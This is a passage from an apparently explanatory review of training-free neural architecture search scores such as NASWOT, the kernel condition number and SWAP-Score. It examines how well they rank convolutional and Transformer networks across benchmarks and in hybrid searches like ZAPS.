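Lai and colleagues acknowledge that discovering the formula is not training-free, since it used the accuracies of 1,000 trained networks for the first result and 500 for the second. That is enough data to fit an ordinary prediction model without the theory. Týbl and Neumann trained such a model on 1,024 NAS-Bench-201 networks, using only simple features of how each cell is connected, and it reached a tau of 0.82 on CIFAR-10. Adding their Fisher eigenvalues and the other training-free scores raised this to 0.86.

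## Whether the rankings carry over to other search spaces, tasks and Transformers

Most of the evidence for training-free measures comes from NAS-Bench-201. Chen and colleagues concluded from their results there that a search which minimises the condition number will tend to find good architectures, and they did not limit this conclusion to that search space. Their searches in the larger DARTS space did find competitive networks, but those results only show how well the selected networks performed, not whether the whole ranking was accurate.

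Critics think NAS-Bench-201 is too easy a test. Mok and colleagues found a tau of at most 0.16 for the condition number in five other search spaces. Krishnakumar and colleagues point out that almost every measure does well on NAS-Bench-201, including several that do badly elsewhere.

### Five search spaces

Ning and colleagues tested several scores on at least 5,000 networks from each of five search spaces. Three of the spaces (NAS-Bench-101, 201 and 301) vary the cell, and the two NDS spaces vary width and depth.

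One of the scores is an older relative of NASWOT, from the first version of Mellor and colleagues' paper. It uses the gradient of the network's output with respect to the image's pixels instead of the weights. For N images, it takes the eigenvalues σ_i of the matrix of correlations between these gradients and computes

-Σ (log σ_i + 1/σ_i)

A tiny constant, left out here, prevents division by zero. The score is highest, at -N, when the gradients are all uncorrelated. For two images, it is -8.9 at a correlation of 0.9, -2.4 at 0.5, and -2 at 0.

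The table shows Kendall's tau with CIFAR-10 accuracy. The gradient norm adds up the sizes of the loss gradients, so it is close to the quantity that Shu and colleagues use in place of the kernel's trace. The method in the last row does require training. It trains one supernet containing all the candidates, then tests each candidate with the shared weights.

| Score | NAS-Bench-101 (part) | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-301 | NDS ResNet | NDS ResNeXt |
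|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASWOT | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Input-gradient score | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.23 | -0.07 | 0.05 |
| Gradient norm | -0.28 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Synflow | -0.06 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Trained supernet | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

NASWOT is the best training-free score in the three spaces that vary connections, though it barely beats the input-gradient score on NAS-Bench-201. Other scores do better in the two spaces that vary width and depth. But NASWOT's 0.46 on ResNeXt is higher than its 0.29 on NAS-Bench-101, so the type of search space doesn't fully explain where it does well. Depth may be part of the problem on NDS ResNet, since Kang and colleagues found that NASWOT scores fall once enough ReLU layers are stacked.

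Testing a score on NAS-Bench-201 alone can be misleading. The input-gradient score orders 80% of pairs correctly there but only about 62% on NAS-Bench-301. The middle 80% of its values on NAS-Bench-301 lie between -132.67 and -132.26, close to the maximum of -128 for a batch of 128 images. Nearly all of these networks therefore have almost uncorrelated input gradients, so the score can barely distinguish them.

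The gradient norm fails for a different reason. Ning and colleagues describe a NAS-Bench-201 cell with three 3-by-3 convolutions in a row, which reaches 88.52% accuracy. Adding a skip connection from its first node to its last raises accuracy to 93.99%, but the gradient norm falls from 1,922 to 19. Without the skip connection, the gradients grow from layer to layer as they pass backwards through the network, and this fault raises the score.

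Combining scores did not solve the problem either. In each of the three cell-based spaces, choosing the better of two networks by a vote among three of that space's best scores gave worse results than using NASWOT alone.

### The bias towards small receptive fields

A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its value. It is 3 pixels wide after one 3-by-3 convolution and 5 after two. A 1-by-1 convolution does not widen it.

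Ning and colleagues inspected the networks that each score ranked highest and found that both NASWOT and the input-gradient score tend to rank networks with small receptive fields too highly. Small receptive fields come from small filters or shallow cells. They don't explain the bias, but it may arise because a unit with a small receptive field responds to local detail, which differs a lot between images, while summing over a large area evens out some of those differences. The scores increase with differences between images, but a classifier also has to recognise objects that cover much of the picture.

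In NAS-Bench-201, the number of convolutions varies so much that its effect can outweigh a wrong preference about filter size. This bias should matter more in a search space where every candidate has many convolutions and filter size is one of the main choices.

FBNet, a space of about 10^21 networks for efficient image recognition, is closer to the second case. Each of its 22 layers has nine options, including three filter sizes. Krishnakumar and colleagues tested 100 random FBNet networks and found a Spearman's rho of -0.09 between the input-gradient score and accuracy, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of that size. FLOPs had the highest correlation of the scores they tried, at 0.65.

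### Scores that hardly depend on the images

Ning and colleagues also computed the scores on images from different datasets and on random noise. Most scores ranked the networks in nearly the same order whichever input they used. A dataset's own images did not always give the best ranking for that dataset.

This makes the scores robust, but if a score gives the same ranking whatever the images are, it can predict accuracy on two tasks only when the same networks do well on both. The three datasets in NAS-Bench-201 are all for image classification, so NASWOT's similar results on them are weak evidence of how it would do on a task that favours different networks.

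SWAP-Score, which counts the distinct on/off patterns of units across a batch, seems to be an exception. Peng and colleagues computed it for 1,000 DARTS networks with inputs of increasing size, up to the full 32 by 32 pixels. As the inputs grew, its correlation with accuracy rose for CIFAR-10 images but fell for random noise.

### Twenty-eight tasks

The broadest test is NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero, in which Krishnakumar and colleagues computed 13 scores on 28 combinations of search space and task. Half of these come from TransNAS-Bench-101, which has one space that varies cells and another that varies the overall layout of the network. Each space has seven tasks:

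- classifying objects
- classifying scenes
- working out how someone shuffled the pieces of an image
- compressing an image and reconstructing it (autoencoding)
- estimating the layout of a room
- estimating which way surfaces face
- labelling every pixel by what it shows

The scores were weakest on autoencoding and room layout in the cell-based TransNAS space, where all of them did poorly on average, including NASWOT and FLOPs, the best two overall. NASWOT may do poorly on autoencoding because it gives higher scores to networks that tell images apart, which a network can do without keeping enough detail to reconstruct them.

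The scores themselves also correlated strongly between tasks that share a search space. Like the noise experiment, this suggests that the scores depend much more on the architecture than on the task.

The suite omits the condition number of the neural tangent kernel, so it tests only one of the two families, the one based on linear regions. It includes the gradient norm, but that doesn't measure how the kernel's eigenvalues compare with one another. Krishnakumar and colleagues say they left out some scores, including those of TE-NAS, because these need a trained supernet. This reason seems mistaken, since TE-NAS prunes an untrained supernet and the condition number can be computed for any single network.

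### Linear regions without ReLU

The tests so far all use convolutional networks. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, work differently. They split their input into tokens (pieces of words or patches of an image). Attention layers update each token with a weighted average of information from the others, and feed-forward layers then process each token separately.

A Transformer's feed-forward layers often use the GELU activation function instead of ReLU. GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The resulting curve has no straight pieces, so a network that uses it has no linear regions to count. Switching to ReLU would not fix this, because the attention weights are also a smooth, nonlinear function of the input.

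Peng and colleagues get around this by recording only whether each unit's output is positive (1), negative (-1) or exactly zero (0). GELU never changes the sign of a number, and exact zeros are very rare, so in practice each unit still has two states, depending on whether its input is above or below zero.

The patterns are still easy to count, but they no longer correspond to linear regions. A ReLU network moves to a new linear formula when one of its units switches on. A GELU unit has no such jump at zero, because its slope approaches 0.5 from both sides. The results on linear regions therefore give no reason to expect a SWAP-Score computed this way to measure expressivity, and any support for using it has to come from experiments.

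### Language Transformers

Serianni and Kalita (2023) created the main test bed for language in *Training-free Neural Architecture Search for RNNs and Transformers*. They sampled 500 small Transformers from FlexiBERT, a space of about 10.6 million designs with two or four layers, different widths and several kinds of attention. They trained each network on web text, then fine-tuned and tested it on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

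Existing measures did poorly. The best, Attention Confidence, measures how strongly the attention layers concentrate on single tokens. Its tau was 0.27, compared with 0.44 for the parameter count.

Peng and colleagues reused the 500 networks and found that SWAP-Score did better. The figures below are Spearman correlations with the overall GLUE score.

| Score | Rho |
|---|---|
| SWAP-Score | 0.711 |
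| Attention Confidence | 0.666 |
| Parameter count | 0.653 |
| Synaptic saliency | 0.177 |
| Activation Distance (the idea behind NASWOT) | 0.031 |
| Jacobian score (the input-gradient score) | 0.016 |

SWAP-Score's lead over Attention Confidence is small compared with the uncertainty in these figures. Attention Confidence's tau of 0.27 in the first paper usually corresponds to a rho of about 0.40, but its rho in the second paper is about 0.27 higher, on the same networks. The parameter count's tau of 0.44 corresponds to a rho of about 0.62, close to its rho in the second paper. The two teams must therefore have computed Attention Confidence differently, and this changed its rho by six times SWAP-Score's lead.

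SWAP-Score may also measure little more than size here. These Transformers have around a million activation values each. A batch of 32 inputs allows about 4.3 billion patterns, so nearly every unit could have its own, and the score would then be close to the number of feed-forward units. Peng and colleagues found that rho stays at about 0.71 whatever the batch size, as it would for a count of units. They compare SWAP-Score with the numbers of parameters and FLOPs, but not with the number of units.

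The near-zero result for Activation Distance, the paper's version of NASWOT, is also surprising. NASWOT normally rises with the number of units, so it should have partly reflected the link between size and GLUE score. Serianni and Kalita warn that measures need to be normalised for parameter count. If they normalised Activation Distance, the result would suggest that activation patterns are almost no use for predicting these networks' GLUE scores once size is accounted for.

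SWAP-Score predicts performance well on most of the individual GLUE tasks but not on RTE, where the network must decide whether one text implies another. RTE has only a few thousand labelled examples, and the networks that do well on it are often not the ones that do well on the other tasks. The score is computed from unlabelled web text, so each network has the same rank for every task, and that single ranking could not have matched both the order on RTE and the order on the other tasks.

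Serianni and Kalita also tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory called the hidden state from each word to the next. On 8,795 of these networks, no existing measure had a tau above 0.28. Applying the formula of the input-gradient score to the hidden states instead of the gradients raised tau to 0.37. They conclude that researchers need to design the measure and the search space together, which means no longer seeking one score that works for every search space.

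### Vision Transformers

Vision Transformers treat patches of an image as tokens. According to the survey *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search*, researchers have also used ideas similar to the condition number to search for Vision Transformer architectures. Two papers have tested how well such measures rank these architectures.

In *Training-free Transformer Architecture Search*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2022), a different team from InTrain's, tested both families on 3,000 networks from the AutoFormer search space. They grouped the networks by size and proposed their own score, the DSS-indicator, which treats attention and feed-forward layers separately. The figures are Kendall's tau.

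| Score | 5–7 million weights | 15–19 million | 23–25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| TE-NAS | -0.04 | -0.25 | -0.08 |
| NASWOT | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| DSS-indicator | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

The TE-NAS score, which combines the condition number and the region count, is useless in the smallest group and misleading in the middle one. NASWOT does better than its results on convolutional networks of equal size would suggest. Each group covers a narrow range of sizes, but the largest networks in the first group still have 40% more weights than the smallest, so size could explain part of NASWOT's tau there. The accuracies come from a trained supernet instead of separate training runs. Earlier work on AutoFormer found that the two give similar accuracies, but small differences could still change the order of networks with nearly equal accuracy.

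The DSS-indicator is by far the best score in this test, but its rho was -0.07 in the FlexiBERT test of Peng and colleagues, so a score designed for one kind of Transformer can evidently fail on another.

*When Training-Free NAS Meets Vision Transformers* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) tested four measures, all based on the kernel, on 100 trained networks from each of two search spaces. The measures included the condition number, the mean entry and the Frobenius norm. Tau ranged from -0.05 to 0.07 in a space of pure vision Transformers, and its highest value was 0.14 in a space that mixes convolutions and attention. Chance alone moves tau by about 0.07 in a sample of 100, so none of the measures clearly worked in the pure space, and the best result in the mixed space is at most weak evidence that a measure works there.

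Zhou and Zhu's explanation is that the kernel mainly reflects how well a network learns low-frequency signals, such as gradual changes in brightness across an image. Attention layers tend to smooth their input, so they also work mainly with low frequencies, while other parts of the network rely on high-frequency detail such as edges. To test this, they varied only the attention layers. Tau rose by 0.28 in the pure space and 0.24 in the mixed one.

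This fits the paper's explanation but does not rule out others. For example, larger attention layers may simply be more accurate and also score higher. The paper's summary of the two spaces lists no options for the attention layers, so it is hard to tell what varied in this test.

Their proposed fix, ViNTK, multiplies each kernel entry by a second factor before taking the mean:

Σ_j α_j² cos(2πb_j · (x - x'))

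The α_j and b_j are fixed numbers that set the strength and frequency of each wave. Zhou and Zhu report a strong correlation between this score and accuracy. A search using the score took 0.8 GPU-days and found a small AutoFormer network with 75.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.3% for the network chosen by the DSS-indicator.

However, the new factor depends only on the two images, not on the network. It is largest when an image is paired with itself, so it gives more weight to the kernel's diagonal. This moves the score from the kernel's mean entry towards its trace. The trace tends to grow with the number of weights, so some of the improvement could come from tracking network size more closely rather than from capturing high frequencies.

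### Which search spaces suit the measures

Three features of NAS-Bench-201 make ranking easier: some cells have broken connections, accuracies range from chance level to 94%, and larger networks are usually more accurate.

Broken connections should help the gradient-based measures most. If a cell blocks the signal, every image produces nearly the same output and nearly the same gradient, so the condition number becomes very large. This fits the results, since the condition number and the input-gradient score both do well on NAS-Bench-201 and poorly almost everywhere else. But TE-NAS and NASWOT still ranked the remaining cells fairly well after Týbl and Neumann removed those with unreachable parts, so broken cells are only part of the explanation.

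The remaining cells still vary widely in accuracy, and much of that variation follows the number of convolutions, as Kang and colleagues' groups showed. A score that roughly tracks this number is therefore enough to put most pairs of these cells in the right order.

NASWOT can do fairly well even when accuracies vary little, as in NAS-Bench-301, where Ning and colleagues describe the differences as small. The link between size and accuracy seems to matter more. NASWOT's tau closely follows that of parameter count across the three cell-based spaces, so it ranks networks well where larger ones are more accurate and poorly elsewhere.

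Someone with a new search space can also train a small sample of networks and use them to learn which scores to trust. Krishnakumar and colleagues used 100 networks from NAS-Bench-201 to fit a model, built from decision trees, that predicts CIFAR-100 accuracy. When the model was given only a description of each architecture, its predictions had a rho of 0.64 with the true accuracies of other networks. When it was given only the 13 scores, rho was 0.91, and adding the description made almost no difference. The scores evidently contain useful information when combined, but using them this way requires training 100 networks first.

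## Whether the measures find the best architectures or only discard the worst

Kendall's tau counts every pair of networks equally, so ranking a broken network below a decent one raises tau as much as ranking the best network above the second best. But a search depends mostly on the right order among the good networks, and a measure can have a fairly high tau and still get that order wrong.

### What a given tau means for the network a search picks

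Suppose first that scores and accuracies follow a joint normal distribution. Kendall's tau then corresponds to an ordinary correlation of

ρ = sin(πτ/2)

The condition number's tau of 0.42 on NAS-Bench-201 gives a ρ of about 0.61. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is expected to lie 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the accuracy of the network with that score should be about 0.61 × 3.24, or 2.0, standard deviations above the mean, which is near the 98th percentile. On NAS-Bench-101, the condition number's tau is roughly 0.10, which gives a ρ of 0.16 and an expected accuracy near the 69th percentile for the top-scoring network.

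These figures are too optimistic because real accuracies are not normally distributed. Most networks in these benchmarks have similar, fairly high accuracies, with a long tail of bad networks below them. Much of a measure's tau can come from separating that tail from the rest.

In an extreme case, a score might rank the worst 30% of networks below all the others but order the networks within each group at random. The two networks come from different groups in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs, and the score orders all of these pairs correctly. In the other 58%, correct and incorrect orderings cancel out on average. Tau is therefore 0.42, the same as the condition number's. But the top-scoring network is a random member of the better 70%, so on average it lies at the 65th percentile, however many candidates the search scores.

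Increasing the number of candidates can help tell these two cases apart. In the normal case, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the expected pick from about the 83rd percentile to the 98th. In the extreme case, the expected pick stays at almost the same percentile.

In *Variation Matters*, Rumiantsev and Coates (2025) ran random searches over pools of candidate networks of different sizes. They scored each candidate ten times, averaged the scores, kept the best candidate, and repeated the search 100 times. The table compares the average accuracy of the chosen networks for a pool of 10 candidates and for the largest pool.

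| Benchmark | Condition number, 10 candidates | Condition number, largest pool | NASWOT, 10 candidates | NASWOT, largest pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101, CIFAR-10 | 90.94% | 90.54% | 91.28% | 92.12% |
| NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-10 | 91.61% | 91.00% | 91.80% | 92.04% |
| NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-100 | 68.05% | 69.83% | 71.76% | 70.78% |
| NAS-Bench-201, ImageNet-16-120 | 40.91% | 41.59% | 40.69% | 42.96% |

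On CIFAR-10, selecting by condition number gave slightly worse networks from the largest pool than from ten candidates. Both results on NAS-Bench-201 are far above the 86.61% that Mellor and colleagues reported for a random pick, so the condition number helps to avoid bad networks, but it doesn't seem to help find better ones when the pool contains more good candidates. CIFAR-100 is an exception, with a gain of 1.8 points. NASWOT gave better results with a larger pool in three of the four rows.

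### Precision among the top K

Ning and colleagues measure separately how well a score identifies the best networks and how well it identifies the worst. Precision among the top K is the share of the networks in the top K percent by score that are also in the top K percent by accuracy. Precision among the bottom K is the equivalent share for the bottom K percent. A random ranking would have a precision of 5% among the top or bottom 5%.

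| Search space | NASWOT, top 5% | NASWOT, bottom 5% | Parameter count, top 5% | Parameter count, bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 (part) | 25.2% | 14.4% | 11.2% | 15.2% |
| NAS-Bench-201 | 15.8% | 79.9% | 28.2% | 55.1% |
| NAS-Bench-301 | 29.6% | 35.7% | 28.6% | 34.7% |
| NDS ResNet | 0.8% | 35.2% | 3.2% | 42.4% |
| NDS ResNeXt | 8.8% | 56.0% | 8.0% | 56.8% |

On NAS-Bench-201, NASWOT finds four-fifths of the worst networks but less than a sixth of the best. The input-gradient score is more lopsided, finding 73.4% of the worst and 8.7% of the best. On NDS ResNet, the 5% of networks that NASWOT ranks highest include fewer of the best networks than a random 5% would.

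NAS-Bench-101 shows the opposite pattern, with NASWOT better at identifying the best networks than the worst. Ning and colleagues note that the accuracies of the best networks are more spread out in this space, which makes those networks easier to tell apart. The space also has few networks that cannot learn, so there are fewer bad networks that are easy to identify.

The dataset matters as well. On ImageNet-16-120, NASWOT's precision at the top of NAS-Bench-201 rises to 31.6%, ahead of the parameter count's 23.8%.

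Ning and colleagues also report the true rank of the best network in each score's top 5%, which is the network someone would get by training all of those networks and keeping the most accurate. For NASWOT on NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, that network is 0.3% of the way down the true ranking, or about 20th out of 6,466. The best of 323 networks chosen at random, which is 5% of the space, would also be expected to rank about 20th. The best network in the top 5% by parameter count ranks in roughly the top three.

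This test directly covers only the measures based on activation patterns and input gradients, not the condition number or the region count.

### Ten bands of accuracy

Mok and colleagues tested the kernel measures among networks of similar accuracy. They divided the networks in NAS-Bench-201 into tenths by accuracy, then drew 100 networks from each tenth and calculated Kendall's tau, repeating this 20 times. In most tenths, the correlations of the condition number, the mean entry and the Frobenius norm varied widely from draw to draw.

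They conclude that these measures may leave a search stuck at a mediocre architecture. They also worry that a measure that works on the full search space may fail once the space is narrowed to its more accurate part, as is commonly done before a search.

The test is harsher than it looks, though, because the accuracies within a band are so close together. In the normal case above, a measure with an overall tau of 0.42 would have a tau of about 0.2 within the top tenth and only 0.04 within a middle tenth, which is less than the chance variation of about 0.07 between samples of 100 networks. Even if a measure works as well as its overall tau implies, its tau in the middle bands should therefore fluctuate widely around a value near zero. The top band is a fairer test, and it matters most for a search.

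### Noise in the scores and in the accuracies

Some of the errors in ranking good networks come from randomness in the scores. To measure how much the choice of images matters, Rumiantsev and Coates gave each network one set of starting weights and scored it on ten random batches of 64 images. NASWOT and the input-gradient score were by far the most stable, while the condition number varied a lot. Scores usually varied less for accurate networks than for inaccurate ones.

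The comparison between measures may be unfair because the printed formula for variability divides the variance by the mean, whereas the usual coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation by the mean. With the printed formula, multiplying every score by ten would make a measure look ten times as variable without changing any ranking. Condition numbers can be very large, so the formula could exaggerate their instability.

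In their searches, they redrew the starting weights as well as the images. They also tried replacing the current best candidate only when a new one's ten scores were significantly higher in a statistical test, a stricter rule than comparing average scores. This raised the accuracy of the chosen networks by 0.49 points on average. With the largest pool on NAS-Bench-101, it raised the condition number's result from 90.54% to 90.92%, no better than averaging achieved with a pool of ten candidates. Noise in the scores is therefore probably not the main reason that the condition number is poor at finding the best networks.

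The accuracies are noisy too. On NAS-Bench-101, accuracy varies more between repeated training runs of the same network than between many of the top networks. Even real accuracies predict each other poorly among the best networks. Dong and Yang compared the validation and test accuracies of the same networks, within and across datasets, and found that the correlations drop sharply when they keep only the best performers.

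### The same measures with two search algorithms

The measures' best result at the top of a ranking comes from TEG-NAS, which combines the condition number, the region count and kernel regression. Chen and colleagues ran it ten times on NAS-Bench-101 with each of two search algorithms, reinforcement learning with a controller (REINFORCE) and evolution. They also ran both algorithms using accuracy after one epoch of training instead of the three measures.

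| Search | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Rank out of 423,624 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, three measures | 94.11% | 0.11 | 12 |
| REINFORCE, one epoch of training | 93.80% | 0.12 | 441 |
| Evolution, three measures | 92.52% | 1.30 | 59,676 |
| Evolution, one epoch of training | 92.17% | 2.19 | 85,891 |
| NASWOT | 91.77% | 0.05 | 118,291 |

The table doesn't include a random pick, which would have an expected rank of about 212,000, the middle of the list. Evolution with the three measures finds a network that ranks above 86% of the space, compared with 72% for NASWOT and 50% for a random pick. Both methods are useful improvements on a random pick, but they are still far from finding the best networks.

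Methods with equal average accuracies have equal ranks, so the ranks seem to be calculated from those averages. Ranked this way, a random pick would probably fall below the middle, because a few very bad networks pull the average down. Ranks also make small differences in accuracy look large in this search space, where only 1.6 percentage points of accuracy separate 12th place from 59,676th.

The benchmark's accuracies are too noisy to show a result much better than REINFORCE's. The search scored 250 networks, and the best of 250 random networks would be expected to rank only about 1,700th, so filtering alone cannot explain the result. The controller must have learned which design choices score well and combined them.

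The search algorithm accounts for much of this result, however, since REINFORCE also reached rank 441 when guided by one epoch of training. It is less clear why evolution did so badly with the same three measures. The paper describes a starting population of 256 random architectures, but the table lists only 250 scored architectures for this search. If both figures apply here, evolution hardly got beyond its random starting population. On CIFAR-100 in NAS-Bench-201, evolution and REINFORCE finished within 0.4 points of each other, so the large gap may be specific to this experiment.

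### Using the scores to choose which networks to train

A measure that can only identify bad networks can still save some training. If it safely discards the worst 30% of candidates, a search can get the same result by training 70 networks instead of 100. This saves much less than choosing a network without training any candidates, but it relies on the part of the ranking that the measures usually get right.

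A score can also choose the starting point for a search that then trains networks. A table by Chen and colleagues includes one such hybrid, Zero-Cost NAS, which relies mainly on synflow. It reached an average rank of 3 on NAS-Bench-101 after training 51 networks, which took about 27 GPU-hours. Using synflow alone gave a rank of 156,663. Other searches in the table trained 150 to 200 networks and reached ranks between 12 and 168. The figures come from different papers, so they don't show exactly how much the scores contributed.

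The most recent test of hybrid use is from September 2026. Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun (2026), in *ZAPS*, built a search that trains 200 networks and uses training-free scores to decide which ones:

1. Choose six scores that correlate with accuracy but not too closely with one another.
2. Train 50 networks. Half come from the 30% of the space that scores best overall, and half come from the whole space, with both halves spread out to cover different kinds of network.
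3. Fit a model that predicts accuracy from the networks' scores and structure.
4. Train the 75 networks for which the model's prediction plus a bonus for uncertainty is highest. Refit the model and repeat once.

They then counted how many of the 100 most accurate networks in NAS-Bench-201 were among the 200 that each method trained. TPE is a search method that learns only from the accuracies of networks it has already trained.

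| How the 200 networks were chosen | Top 100 found, CIFAR-10 | Top 100 found, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Highest NASWOT scores | 0% | 7% |
| Highest synflow scores | 22% | 36% |
| TPE | 35.4% | 50.5% |
| ZAPS, model uses structure only | 31.1% | 43.4% |
| ZAPS, model uses scores only | 47.8% | 58.7% |
| ZAPS, full version | 52.3% | 65.8% |

Of the scores tested, NASWOT correlates best with accuracy, with a Spearman's rho of 0.775 on CIFAR-10, but none of the 200 networks it ranks highest is among the 100 most accurate. The best of those 200 is slightly less accurate than the best of 200 random networks is on average. Combining all thirteen available scores by multiplying their ranks also found none of the top 100 on CIFAR-10.

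The scores are much more useful when a model learns from trained networks how to interpret them. Removing the scores from the model lowered ZAPS's result on CIFAR-10 by about 21 percentage points, while removing the network structure lowered it by less than five. A possible explanation is that NASWOT's errors are systematic. It scores networks with small filters too highly, which puts the wrong networks at the top, but a model trained on some measured accuracies can learn to correct for this.

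ZAPS chose its six scores using accuracies from the whole benchmark, which a real search would not have. Touayouch and colleagues checked how much this mattered by using scores chosen on a different dataset. With at least 200 trained networks, the results changed by no more than 5.2 points.

The advantage also depends on the goal and the search space. ZAPS was not clearly better at finding the single best network on CIFAR-10 than BANANAS, a search method that does not use training-free scores. Its lead in finding the top 100 networks almost disappeared on CIFAR-100 with 500 trained networks. On a sample of 9,781 networks from NAS-Bench-101, its lead over TPE grew from 4.3 points with 100 trained networks to 26 points with 500.

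The thirteen scores include NASWOT and the parameter count but not the condition number or the region count. ZAPS is therefore good evidence that activation patterns can help guide a search that trains some networks, but it does not show whether the kernel's condition number can do the same.
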